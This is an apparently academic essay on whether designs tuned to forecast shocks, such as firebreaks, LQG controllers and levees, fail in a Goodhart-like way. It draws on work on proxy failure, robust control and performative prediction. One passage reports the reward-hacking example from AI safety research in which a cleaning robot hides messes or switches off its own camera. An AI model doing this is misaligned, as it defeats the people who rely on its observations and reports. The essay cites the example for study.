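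Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, examine what happens without that assumption. A utility is state-dependent if an outcome's value can depend on the state in which it occurs. If we allow this, many probabilities fit the same preferences, provided they give positive probability to the same states. If $P$ and a utility $U$ describe someone's choices, then $Q$ and the utility $V = wU$, where $w$ is the same ratio as before, describe them equally well, because $P(s)\,U$ and $Q(s)\,V$ are equal in every state.

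So if a forest agency leaves the northern half of its forest almost unprotected, an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether the agency expects few fires there or cares little about what burns. Even a complete list of the agency's choices among firebreak plans wouldn't show which, because those choices depend only on the probability of each fire multiplied by the loss from it.

A richer set of choices can show whether the agency neglects the north because of its forecast or its values. Schervish and colleagues prove a theorem, similar to one Karni published in 1985, that shows how to find a unique state-dependent utility. Their method uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment decides both the state and the prize. For the forest, one might ask the agency to compare two lotteries with the same known odds of starting a fire that destroys ten hectares, one in the north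 and the other in the south. Because the odds are given, the agency's forecast doesn't affect its answer. If it is indifferent, it values the two regions equally, and its neglect of the north must come from the forecast. Nobody can run such a lottery with real lightning, but the agency can still say which one it would prefer.

A wrong forecast thus differs from a wrong loss, even where the agency's actual budget doesn't reveal the difference. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the related argument that representations which determine the same preferences, including state-dependent ones, are not all psychologically equivalent and can attribute very different beliefs to a person. The results from decision theory therefore support the unifying view's claim that the two errors lead to the same choices and the same costs, but not the stronger claim that there is only one kind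 of error, since the forester who misjudged the climate would give different answers from the one who undervalued the town.

### Where the equivalence fails

The identity fails for any shock that the forecast rules out. If $Q(s)$ is zero and $P(s)$ is not, the shock adds nothing to the average under $Q$, whatever finite weight $w(s)$ multiplies its loss. Such shocks include some of the most worrying cases, such as a pest that nobody has recorded or a fire that jumps farther than any in the simulator. One could try to preserve the equivalence by adding an amount for the missing shock to the losses from all the others. But the result would no longer be a reweighting of $L$, because the loss assigned to a small southern fire would include the damage from an unrelated pest.

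A different result about proxies applies here, from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that Neth analyses. In the model, the value of a situation depends on several features, the proxy includes only some of them, and improving any feature uses up limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on an omitted feature could instead improve one the proxy includes.

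We can apply this to the forest by treating the protection of each region as a feature. If the forecast for the quiet region is exactly zero, the modelled loss is $1/r_1$, and the designer minimizes it by moving all the protection to the busy region. A single shock in the quiet region can then cause an unlimited loss. But with a forecast of 1%, the quiet region still keeps about 9% of the protection, and the theorem does not cover that case.

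Neth also argues that the theorem alone doesn't establish that maximizing a proxy does harm. Suppose the true value is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$. In one of Neth's examples, the maximizer ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero, for a true value of about 4.25. That is worse than starting from 3 and 3, which total 6, but better than starting from 2 and 2, which total 4. The second case doesn't end in a loss because $y$ can't go below zero. A rule that every region must have at least a tenth of the protection would have a similar effect in the forest. The designer who ruled out shocks in the quiet region would then lose at most 10 from each shock there.

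The other limit is that the equivalence holds in only one direction. The weight $w$ depends on the shock but not on the design, so a wrong forecast can change how much each shock counts but not which design does better against a given shock. If one design loses more than another in every shock, it also has a higher average loss under every forecast, so a designer with the right loss will never choose it.

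A wrong loss can easily lead to such a choice. In Carlson and Doyle's forest, the correct loss is the fraction of the grid without trees after the fire. If the designer counts only the trees that burn, the best layout is an empty grid, where nothing can burn. Its correct loss is 1, the worst possible, wherever the spark lands. A grid with two separate patches of trees does better for every spark, since at least one patch survives. A designer using the correct loss would therefore reject the empty grid under any distribution of sparks.

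Every tuned design is thus right for some set of shocks, namely the forecast ones, whereas many products of misspecified rewards are not right for any. Except where a forecast rules out some shocks, wrong forecasts amount to a special, fairly well-behaved class of wrong loss functions. General results about proxies apply to tuned designs, but an alarming example of a misspecified reward may have no counterpart among them.

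### Candidate designs and "proxy failure"

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest argument for unification. It argues that Goodhart's law and similar observations in education, biology and AI have a common mechanism, and it introduced the term "proxy failure", which Neth uses. When a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy, this creates pressure that tends to weaken the relationship between the proxy and the goal. In the paper's opening example, French officials in Hanoi in 1902 paid a bounty for rat tails, and people soon began to farm rats.

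John and colleagues define agents broadly enough to include firebreak layouts as well as rat farmers. An agent need not be conscious or even active, and it can be a strategy or an action that some process selects. Under this definition, the designer is the regulator, a low actual cost is the goal, the modelled cost is the proxy and the candidate layouts are the agents.

The two conditions that John and colleagues give for the pressure to arise also hold. The first is that the proxy has consequences for the agents. It does here, because the search keeps layouts with a low modelled cost and discards the rest. The second is that some ways of improving the proxy are at least partly independent of the goal, and removing protection from a region with few forecast shocks is one such way.

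John and colleagues come closest to discussing shocks when they explain why proxies are fragile. Any proxy reflects a finite set of environments, such as the one in which developers trained an AI system, but there are infinitely many possible future environments. They conclude that even random change in a complex environment should tend to make the proxy diverge from the goal. This is plausible as a claim about what could happen, but it doesn't establish how probable the harmful changes are. In the two-region forest, shocks in the quiet region can be several times as common as forecast before the tuned design does worse than an even split. John and colleagues also say that rigorous testing is still needed for one supporting hypothesis, that greater complexity makes the best choice under the proxy less likely to be the best for the goal.

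One of the biological examples that John and colleagues give, evolutionary mismatch, has the structure of a tuned design. In a mismatch, a trait that suited past conditions does harm in new ones. Selection favoured bodies that put on weight easily because this helped when food was uncertain, but the same trait can damage health when food is plentiful. The harm comes from the change in conditions, not from a badly written goal. However, the three areas they examine in detail are addiction, performance targets in companies and signals between animals, and none of these is mainly about damage from outside shocks.

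They also argue that their single mechanism covers all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants. They describe the regressional and extremal variants as problems of inference, in which the optimizer changes nothing in the world but moves to a region where the proxy is a poor approximation. These errors begin to matter when someone acts on them. In the two-region example, the search through layouts is a problem of this kind until the agency builds the layout it has chosen.

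The pressure does not have to end in failure. In a 2023 University of Bonn interview, *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?*, Oliver Braganza, one of the four authors, says that competition between firms restrains it. A company whose internal targets lead it to make useless products will go out of business, so its managers have a reason to watch those targets. This restraint works best when failures come soon and often. An agency that has tuned its firebreaks to the wrong fires might go decades before a fire exposes the mistake, and its low losses in ordinary years would seem to confirm the plan.

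Several of the commentaries published with the article dispute how much the term should cover. Pernu argues that proxy failure is more than the failure of a signal, because the controlled system responds to the controller and exploits the signal for its own benefit. If we accept this condition, a forest tuned to a misleading fire record is a case of bad information rather than proxy failure, because patches of trees don't respond to a controller or exploit a signal.

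Kapeller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from examples in academic life. Scientific publishers earn margins of 20 to 40%, helped by public subsidies, monopoly rights and researchers who write and review papers for free. Profit would therefore be a poor measure of these firms' performance even if nobody optimized it harder. Kapeller and colleagues point out that many proxies fail this way, without a feedback loop that widens the gap between proxy and goal.

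In their reply, John and colleagues accept this and divide proxy failure into two kinds. In open proxy failure, the proxy is poor for reasons external to the optimization. In closed proxy failure, the only kind their original definition covered, the optimization itself makes the proxy worse. They consider the distinction crucial because relying more on the proxy may still help when the failure is open, but tends to make things worse when it is closed.

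The two-region forest is hard to classify as an open or a closed failure. If we go by the cause, it is open, since the forecast was wrong by 49 percentage points before the designer started, and tuning didn't change that. If we go by the effect of relying more on the proxy, the answer depends on how far the designer has gone. Further tuning helps up to the even split, as it can in an open failure, and does harm beyond it, as in a closed one. The unifying view reasonably covers the harm beyond the even split, which comes from optimization in the sense that stopping earlier would have avoided it. But the reply's definition of closed failure requires the proxy to get worse, and whether it does depends on what we take the proxy to be. The modelled cost becomes a worse guide to the next step, while the forecast is no worse than before.

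### Tuning to a short record

The most explicit support for the unifying view is that forecasts usually come from limited records. *Take Goodhart Seriously* divides a trained model's shortfall from the best possible model into three parts. Approximation error arises when the best possible model is not among those the developer can represent. Optimization error arises when the search fails to find the best model that the developer can represent. Estimation error arises from using a sample instead of the full range of situations the model will face.

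The same breakdown of error applies to the forest. The designer can choose any split and finds the exact minimum, so approximation and optimization error are both zero. The tuned design has a loss of 6.03 and the best design has a loss of 2.00, so the entire difference of 4.03 is estimation error.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* singles out estimation error because it changes the objective, whereas the other two only keep the developer from reaching it. The paper therefore argues that estimation error "can be seen as a second source of misspecification", alongside the difficulty of writing down what people want. It adds that its reasoning about Goodhart's law also applies to the gap between an objective measured on the sample and the same objective measured on the full population, which in the forest are $J_Q$ and $J_P$.

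This is very nearly the claim at issue, but the paper is about general-purpose AI systems and doesn't discuss firebreaks, banks or other designs that face outside shocks. It also asserts the extension without showing how the results on heavy-tailed error apply when the error comes from a sample.

A short record is most dangerous for shocks so rare that it may miss them, which are also the shocks for which the reweighting identity breaks down. Suppose 1% of shocks come in the quiet region, and the designer has a record of 100 independent shocks. The chance that none of them came in the quiet region is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. In that case, a designer who takes the record literally will rule such shocks out and leave the region with no protection. Modest errors in the estimate do far less damage. If the true share is 2%, there is a 27% chance that the record contains exactly one such shock,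 but forecasting 1% as a result does very little harm.

In machine learning, tuning a model too closely to a sample is called overfitting. As training continues, the model keeps improving on its training data, while its performance on new data first improves and then may decline. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in another commentary on John and colleagues, cite what Sohl-Dickstein (2022) calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, which holds that very efficient optimization of a proxy reliably becomes harmful to the goal, not merely useless. Overfitting is the central example. The parallel with a forecast is close because the training data stand in for the data the model will process later, just as the fire record stands in for future fires.

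The strong version goes too far as a general rule for tuned designs. With a true share of 2% and a forecast of 1%, full optimization lowers the actual cost from 2.00 at the even split to 1.30. It overshoots the best split, but this adds only about 0.02 to the cost, against a gain of 0.70. The strong version fits the case with equal shares much better, since the same tuned design there has triple the cost of the even split.

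However, overfitting in the usual sense can't explain that case. The standard test for it compares a model's results on two samples from the same source. If half of all shocks came in the quiet region, the chance that a record of 100 shocks would show at most one there is less than one in $10^{28}$. A designer who forecast 1% must therefore have had a biased record, or the shocks must have changed after the record ended.

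*Take Goodhart Seriously* defines estimation error broadly enough to include both an unlucky sample from an unchanged climate and an accurate record of a climate that has since changed. It defines the population as the real situations that a system meets after deployment, and it notes that real datasets are often biased as well as finite. For example, an image classifier learned to recognize insects partly by the leaves behind them, and it may fail when the insects appear against another background. More photographs of insects on leaves would not have helped. Similarly, collecting more years of data from the old climate would correct the unlucky sample, but it would only make the designer more confident in the outdated record.

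## The case that the failures have different causes

The two forest agencies in the reweighting example need different advice, even though they end up with the same firebreaks and the same losses. The agency that misjudged the climate needs better fire records, but another century of records would not change the plan of the agency that forgot the town, because its forecast is already perfect. Using one name for both failures may therefore mislead people about how to correct them.

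The case against the Goodhart label, like the case for it, is largely a reconstruction. It draws on a risk-averse version of the forest model, a control problem from 1978 and the ways AI researchers classify accidents.

### Disasters under a correct forecast

A forest tuned to an accurate forecast can still suffer rare, ruinous fires, so wrong forecasts are not the whole problem. To remove these fires, Newman and colleagues kept the forecast and changed the objective. Their designer maximizes average utility instead of average yield. The utility of a fire that burns a fraction $s$ of the forest is

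$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the designer's attitude to risk. At $\alpha = 1$, maximizing utility is the same as minimizing the average burned area. At lower values, each additional hectare burned matters more when less forest remains. For example, at $\alpha = -3$ a fire that burns 90% of the forest reduces utility 143 times as much as one that burns 50%, although it burns only 1.8 times the area. For any negative $\alpha$, losing the entire forest is infinitely bad.

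This changes the best patch sizes. In two dimensions, with a fixed amount of firebreak, they satisfy

$$p\,s^{3/2}(1-s)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda,$$

where $p$ is the local density of sparks and $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the amount of firebreak. The ordinary design has $\alpha = 1$, so the factor $(1-s)^{\alpha-1}$ disappears. At $\alpha = -3$ it becomes $1/(1-s)^4$, which hardly affects small patches but penalizes very large ones heavily. If $\lambda$ stayed the same, a patch that would have covered half the forest would shrink to about 24% of it.

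The risk-averse designs give up little yield. On a 128 by 128 grid with a Gaussian forecast, the ordinary design has a mean yield of 0.904. The risk-averse designs yield 0.900 at $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 at $\alpha = -5$, and they eliminate fires that burn everything. Newman and colleagues caution that the loss could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks take up more land.

A defender of the Goodhart label can reply that average yield was a misspecified objective. The ordinary design has the highest average yield, but a forester who dreads losing everything would rank it below the risk-averse designs.

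The two-region example supports this reply, because a wrong loss can produce the same rise and fall in performance there as a wrong forecast. Suppose shocks arrive exactly as forecast, 99% in the busy region and 1% in the quiet one. The designer cares about the average squared loss, which makes a loss of 10 a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, but tunes to the ordinary average as a proxy. As the busy region's share of protection rises from 50% to the tuned design's 91%, the proxy improves throughout. The average squared loss falls from 4.00 to 1.78 at a share of 82%, then climbs to 2.40.

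The reply is good, but it gives up part of the original claim, that $J_Q$ fails as a proxy for $J_P$. Here the two are equal, and the fault is in $L$. A company that owned thousands of separate forests and could absorb the loss of any one of them might want the highest average yield, and would then have no reason to reject the ordinary design. Manning and colleagues point out that the forest models they study all assume a cost proportional to fire size, and that a cost function that weights large events heavily can cut off the power law. The forester can therefore get rid of the disasters without changing any belief about sparks.

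Newman and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that their design would also cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and with changes in the sparks, because its largest patches are smaller. In the two-region example, the best design for squared losses does cope better with changed shocks. It gives the quiet region about 18% of the protection. Under the forecast, its average unsquared loss is 1.26, against 1.20 for the tuned design. If half the shocks come in the quiet region, its loss is 3.42, against 6.03. One precaution can help against both problems even if they have different causes.

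### A controller that fails under the noise it was built for

Other failures come from the system and have little to do with the shocks. John Doyle, who later co-wrote the forest model, gave a very clear example in 1978 involving linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method of automatic control. The engineer describes a machine with linear equations, assumes that Gaussian noise disturbs it, and chooses a penalty that grows with the square of the errors and of the control effort. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the machine's state from noisy measurements, and a feedback rule turns the estimate into a command. If the equations and the noise model are right, no other controller has a lower average penalty, so an LQG controller is a tuned design in the full sense.

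When sensors can measure the whole state exactly, the engineer needs no filter, and the optimal feedback rule has a generous safety margin. In the standard continuous-time case, the machine stays stable no matter how much harder the motor pushes than the engineer assumed. But as Ursu and Toader recount, Doyle showed that LQG control, which relies on a filter to estimate the state, guarantees no margin at all.

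The machine in the example has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a sensor that measures only the first:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + m\,u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

Here $u$ is the command to the motor, and $m$ is the motor's strength, which the engineer believes to be 1. The noise $w$ disturbs both equations equally with intensity $\sigma$, and $v$ is measurement noise with intensity 1. Without control, the states grow exponentially. The engineer minimizes the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, where $q$ sets how much accuracy matters relative to effort.

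The optimal command is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimated states, with $f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$. The filter corrects each estimate by $d$ times the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, with $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. If $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, $d$ and $f$ are both about 4.24.

Now suppose that the noise is exactly as modelled but the motor is slightly too strong. Whether the machine is stable depends on a fourth-degree polynomial, and all its coefficients must be positive. The constant term is

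$$1 + (1-m)\,df,$$

which is positive only if $m < 1 + 1/(df)$. With $d$ and $f$ at 4.24, the limit is about 1.056. If the motor is 6% stronger than the engineer believes, the states grow without bound and so does the cost. A motor about 8% too weak also destabilizes the machine.

No choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ makes this controller safe. As both approach zero, $d$ and $f$ approach 4 and the upper limit approaches 1.0625, its highest possible value. When both are 100, an excess of 0.7% is enough to cause instability. Larger values reduce the tolerance towards zero.

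The failure in Doyle's example comes from an error in the equation for the motor. The forecast of the noise was already exact, and the cost function was the one the engineer wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that we should trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction instead of automatically blaming the objective. Doyle's example is a failure of execution, because the controller issues the right command for the modelled machine but the real motor responds slightly differently.

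Failures in real projects are harder to diagnose than the one in Doyle's example, where only $m$ changes. According to *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)*, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in a 1975 simulation of rough seas, and LQG control of an F-8C aircraft gave disappointing results in the same year. The paper attributes the trouble to uncertainty about the system. But a rough sea is an outside shock, and the submarine's behaviour alone doesn't show whether the engineers had misjudged the sea or the submarine.

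One could still call this a wrong forecast by counting the motor's strength as part of the shock and saying that the engineer gave probability one to $m = 1$. "Shock" would then cover any fact the designer had wrong, not just events from outside, and the claim about expected shocks would become a claim about mistakes in general. The reweighting identity would still fail, because it does not hold for events to which the forecast gives probability zero.

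The motor error also differs from an ordinary gust of wind because its size depends on the controller's own command. It adds an unexpected push of $(m-1)u$ to the second equation, so a larger correction produces a larger error, which then requires another correction.

### A false noise model can make the controller safer

The engineer can repair much of this fragility by changing the noise model, even though that model was correct. Suppose the engineer designs the filter as if the noise $w$ disturbed only the second equation and were far stronger than it really is. The feedback rule stays the same. The table below shows the results for $q = 1$. The last column is the average cost if the motor has its expected strength and the noise follows the original model with $\sigma = 1$.

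| Noise model used to design the filter | Motor strengths for which the machine is stable | Average cost under the true noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: both equations, intensity 1 | 0.92 to 1.056 | 401 |
| False: second equation only, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 1,019 |
| False: second equation only, intensity $10^6$ | 0.52 to 6.05 | about 240,000 |
| False: second equation only, intensity $10^{12}$ | 0.47 to more than 160 | about 6.4 billion |

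With perfect measurements of both states, the machine is stable for any motor strength above 0.47, so the most extreme false model almost restores the original safety margin.

The imaginary noise works because it enters where the motor error does. In the correct model, noise always disturbs both equations equally, so a push on the second equation alone has zero probability, and the optimal filter doesn't allow for one. In the false model, such pushes are common and large, so the filter gives the measurements much more weight, and the controller reacts quickly when the motor does something unexpected.

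Exaggerating the noise arbitrarily doesn't have this effect. If the engineer raises the noise intensity to $10^{12}$ but leaves the noise in both equations, the upper limit falls from 1.056 to about 1.0000002. Moving the noise to the second equation without raising its intensity isn't enough either, since the machine is then stable only for strengths from 0.91 to 1.08.

A filter that gives the measurements so much weight also passes their errors on to the motor. If the motor is exactly as expected, the average cost of the controller in the last row is about 16 million times that of the optimal one, so nobody would want it for this machine. An intensity of 100 is a more reasonable compromise, because it makes the average cost only two and a half times as high and lets the machine tolerate a motor that is 35% too strong. An engineer who thinks the motor could be 10% too strong should prefer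 this false model to the true one, because with a motor that strong the optimal controller would let the machine run away.

Engineers developed this trick into a method called loop transfer recovery. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) described an adjustment procedure that brings a controller with an estimator closer and closer to the stability and robustness of one with full measurements. The method doesn't work for every machine, and Ursu and Toader show that a controller repaired with it can lose its robustness too.

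Lecchini, Gevers and Maciejowski (2006), in *An Iterative Feedback Tuning Procedure for Loop Transfer Recovery*, describe the idea behind such methods, which is to treat the noise settings as "design variables, rather than models of the real world". Their own procedure tunes a controller by experiments on the actual machine. The engineer injects artificial noise, then repeats the experiment with the same noise. The real disturbances differ between the two runs, so their effect cancels out of the estimate that guides the tuning. The engineer therefore optimizes against artificial shocks and deliberately excludes the effect of real ones. In a simulated example, the procedure gave good stability margins at all three noise settings tested, although the margins shrank slightly as the controller became faster.

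A newer approach treats the noise model as a forecast that might be wrong. In *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025) let the noise at each time step follow any distribution close enough to the assumed one, and minimize the average cost under the worst of these. They prove that the best controller is still linear. They also consider the case where the range of possible distributions depends on the controller's decisions, which is closer to the motor error.

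These methods complicate the idea that $J_Q$ is a proxy for $J_P$, because an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee a good proxy. In Doyle's example $Q$ starts out equal to $P$, and the engineer gets a safer controller by moving $Q$ away from $P$. The quality of the proxy depends on how the design that minimizes $J_Q$ performs in the real world, where the motor may be too strong and firebreaks may have gaps. For the same reason, a forest agency whose crews often leave gaps might deliberately enter more fires into its model than it expects.

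This partly supports the Goodhart reading. An engineer who picks a false $Q$ because of the controller it produces is choosing a score for its effects, much as a school chooses a test, and a score can be useful without describing anything accurately. But Doyle's controller fails even though $Q$ matches $P$, so a wrong forecast cannot explain every case of fragility in tuned designs.

### False beliefs and wrong aims

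*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a related distinction, sorting AI accidents by where the design process went wrong. In one class, the designer gives the system the wrong objective, and maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In another, the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the system learned from too little or badly chosen data, or with too simple a model.

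The running example is a robot that cleans offices. If its reward depends only on seeing no mess, it might cover messes up or switch off its own camera. More knowledge about offices would only help it find better hiding places. A second robot, with the right reward, might use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous. This second robot would behave well if it knew more about factories.

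One way to distinguish the failures is to ask what information would have prevented each one. If the agency that misjudged the climate learned that half of all fires will start in the quiet region, it would switch to the even split and cut its average loss from 6.03 to 2.00. The agency that forgot the town already has an accurate forecast, so it would change its plan only if someone pointed out that its loss function leaves out the town. Neither correction would help the engineer in Doyle's example, who needs to measure the motor.

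Amodei and colleagues also describe an intermediate class that fits neither description well. The designer knows the right objective, or could judge any single case, but can't do so often, so the system extrapolates from a few judgements. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. If it throws away something valuable, it has a false belief about what its owners want. Because the robot has to learn its aim, it is hard to separate a mistaken belief from a mistaken aim.

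Neth's analysis of proxies appears at first to favour the view that the failures have different causes, since it traces the harm to features the proxy leaves out. Neth mentions natural disasters only as one of several unrelated reasons things might get worse during optimization, and says they are not part of the model. On this reading, a fire in the neglected region is bad luck that coincided with the tuning.

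An appendix to *Against Proxy Optimization* makes this less clear. It reinterprets each feature as an expected value under some probability function, and Neth says that all the results still hold. The model can then include an uncertain fire season, but it can't represent a wrong forecast of one. That would require two probability functions, one for what the designer expects and one for what happens, and the model has only one.

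Neth's conditions for harm suggest dividing the failures differently, by whether the designer omits something or merely gives it the wrong weight. One condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted feature starts above its lowest possible level, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the starting point. Maximizing the proxy will then eventually make things worse than doing nothing. An agency that starts from the even split and rules out shocks in the quiet region meets this condition if such shocks do occur, whereas an agency that forecasts 1% has left nothing out. An omission can be a false belief, such as leaving out a kind of fire, or a wrong aim, such as leaving out a kind of damage.

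The two errors can also combine. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a reward as a mixture of what people find acceptable and a spurious component. The spurious component may correlate with acceptability in the training data, so the reward predicts acceptability well. If that correlation changes when people start using the system, maximizing the reward can produce outputs that score highly on the spurious component but are not acceptable. The paper gives a small example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward had looked predictive.

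Suppose a forest agency cares about houses but counts burned hectares. For 15 years, large fires destroy many houses and small fires destroy few, so hectares are a good measure. Then fires begin to start at the edge of a town, where a small one can destroy a whole street. To protect those houses, the agency would have needed both to expect fires there and to count houses instead of hectares. Neither correction would have been enough alone, so although the two errors are distinct, it makes no sense to ask what share of the damage each one caused.

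### How much a broad label explains

If "Goodhart's law" covers all of these failures, it may explain little about any of them. Under the very broad definition in the online essay *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a Goodhart failure occurs when a change falls short of our expectations and, on learning this, we see that we should have intervened differently. This definition covers the misjudged climate, the forgotten town and the overly strong motor. It also seems to cover someone who takes a taxi to the station and misses the train because the timetable was out of date.

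Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, extends the related term "proxy failure" to all adaptive control systems and holds that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view the observer takes. Manheim and Garrabrant say that people have interpreted Goodhart's law so widely that its meaning may have become ambiguous.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* has a better reason for using a broad label. It argues that training errors and misspecified objectives both create gaps between what developers intend and what a model does, and that without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers can't distinguish them from the gaps that lead to collapse under strong optimization. This argument about what developers can know in advance can justify the same caution towards every gap, but it doesn't show that the gaps have the same cause. The paper itself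 uses separate terms for approximation, estimation and optimization error.

The differences between causes matter more after a failure. An agency that knows only that its plan failed because of Goodhart's law can't tell whether to buy better climate data, rewrite its objective or inspect the firebreaks. If it picks the wrong remedy, it may spend years improving a forecast that didn't cause the failure.

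Manheim and Garrabrant's own definition is narrower and more useful, because it requires optimization to cause the collapse. The missed train doesn't qualify, since the timetable would have been just as wrong for someone who had planned less carefully. Both versions of the two-region example can qualify. One does when the designer starts from the even split and cares about squared losses, and the other does when the designer starts with less protection in the busy region and has the wrong forecast. In each case, stopping the optimization earlier would have given a better result. The narrower definition can therefore include both a wrong aim and a wrong forecast without covering every mistake.

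It is less clear that this covers Doyle's controller. Giving up some optimality doesn't automatically make the machine safer, as exaggerating the noise in both equations shows. A common industrial controller, tuned by a general rule with no noise model, keeps the same machine stable for any motor strength above about 0.33, although it tolerates less delay than the LQG controller. Its tolerance for a strong motor comes from its structure and the tuning rule, and an engineer would not get it just by stopping the LQG calculation early.

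## When the design changes the shocks it was built for

Acting on an accurate forecast can make it wrong. In Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example, the wind map was right until the planner started building. On this causal account, tuned designs fail because the designer treats the shocks as fixed when they depend on the design. *Take Goodhart Seriously* mentions the same problem in AI training, where a recommendation system changes the habits it learns from, but leaves it out of the main argument on the grounds that the research is too preliminary.

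### The missing term

Write $P_x$ for the distribution of shocks once design $x$ is in place. The actual cost is then

$$J_P(x) = \sum_s P_x(s)\,L(x,s)$$

Suppose $x$ is a single number, such as the height of a levee. A small change in $x$ changes the actual cost at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_P}{dx} = \sum_s P_x(s)\,\frac{\partial L(x,s)}{\partial x} + \sum_s \frac{\partial P_x(s)}{\partial x}\,L(x,s)$$

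The first sum is the design's effect on the loss from each shock, with the probabilities held fixed. The second is its effect on the probabilities. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) divides the slope of a machine-learning model's loss in the same way. A designer who assumes that the shocks won't respond leaves out the second sum and stops tuning when the first reaches zero. Better records don't solve this, because even if the forecast matches $P_x$ exactly at the chosen design, the actual expected loss may still slope steeply there.

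### Stable and optimal solutions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a framework for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution. A stable solution has the lowest average loss of any candidate on the distribution that it brings about, so retraining on the new data would leave it unchanged. An optimal solution has the lowest average loss when each candidate is judged on the distribution that it would itself bring about.

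They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A visible feature $X$ is either +1 or −1. The forecaster announces that the probability of heads is $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the influence of the announcement. With squared error as the penalty, the best $\theta$ for data from before any announcement is $\mu$, the stable one is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

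If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2 and $X$ is +1, a forecaster who relies on the old data announces 70%, and the announcement raises the true probability to 74%. Repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, which is exactly right, and the average penalty falls from 0.194 to 0.188. But the optimal forecast is 83%. Heads then comes up only 77% of the time, yet the penalty falls to 0.183 because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. *Performative Prediction* gives a second reason, besides errors in the model of the system, why an accurate forecast may not be the best one to optimize against. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) raises a similar doubt about predictors that shape their own data. It constructs some whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, then asks whether they have any real value.

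Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable solution if the loss is well-behaved and the distribution doesn't respond too strongly to the design. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal solutions are close together. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable solution can be the worst one available. In a version of their example, the designer chooses a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the shock is $z = 0.75\,\theta$, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2 - \theta z$. Each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, so it shrinks towards zero. Once the shock responds, the loss is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is highest at zero. Each round of retraining therefore lowers the loss on the latest data but raises the loss after the shock responds.

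Later methods try to estimate the missing term. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm compares recent models with the data that followed each one and uses the differences to predict how the next change will shift the distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that an optimal solution is usually much harder to find than a stable one, because the designer has to learn how the world would respond to designs nobody has tried. The survey also notes that the basic framework has no memory, so the same design always produces the same distribution. This describes forests and towns poorly, because their response can take decades, but some later versions include memory.

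Kehrenberg and colleagues warn against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. If a navigation system sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road, the road becomes congested, although no driver has manipulated anything. This is a good objection to the popular version of the law, which concerns measures that become targets. It is weaker against Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, which doesn't require anyone to manipulate the measure.

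### The Lucas critique

Economists described this problem decades before machine-learning researchers did. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that governments could not reliably compare new policies using equations fitted to past data, because even accurate equations described how people had behaved under the old policies. Suppose unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was unexpectedly high. If a government then keeps inflation high to create jobs, people come to expect it and set wages to match, so the extra jobs disappear.

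Manheim and Garrabrant list the Lucas critique as closely related to Goodhart's law, but the critique requires neither a proxy nor hard optimization. A government that changed its policy for no good reason would still change how people behave.

A year after Lucas's paper, Kydland and Prescott applied similar reasoning to flood plains, in a passage quoted at length in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments* (Ouazad and Kahn, 2025). Suppose it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, but that once houses stand there, the government should protect them with levees. People who foresee this will build because they expect protection. The houses and the levee then each make sense given the other. In the terms of performative prediction, this is a stable solution, while the optimal one leaves the flood plain empty.

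### Building behind levees

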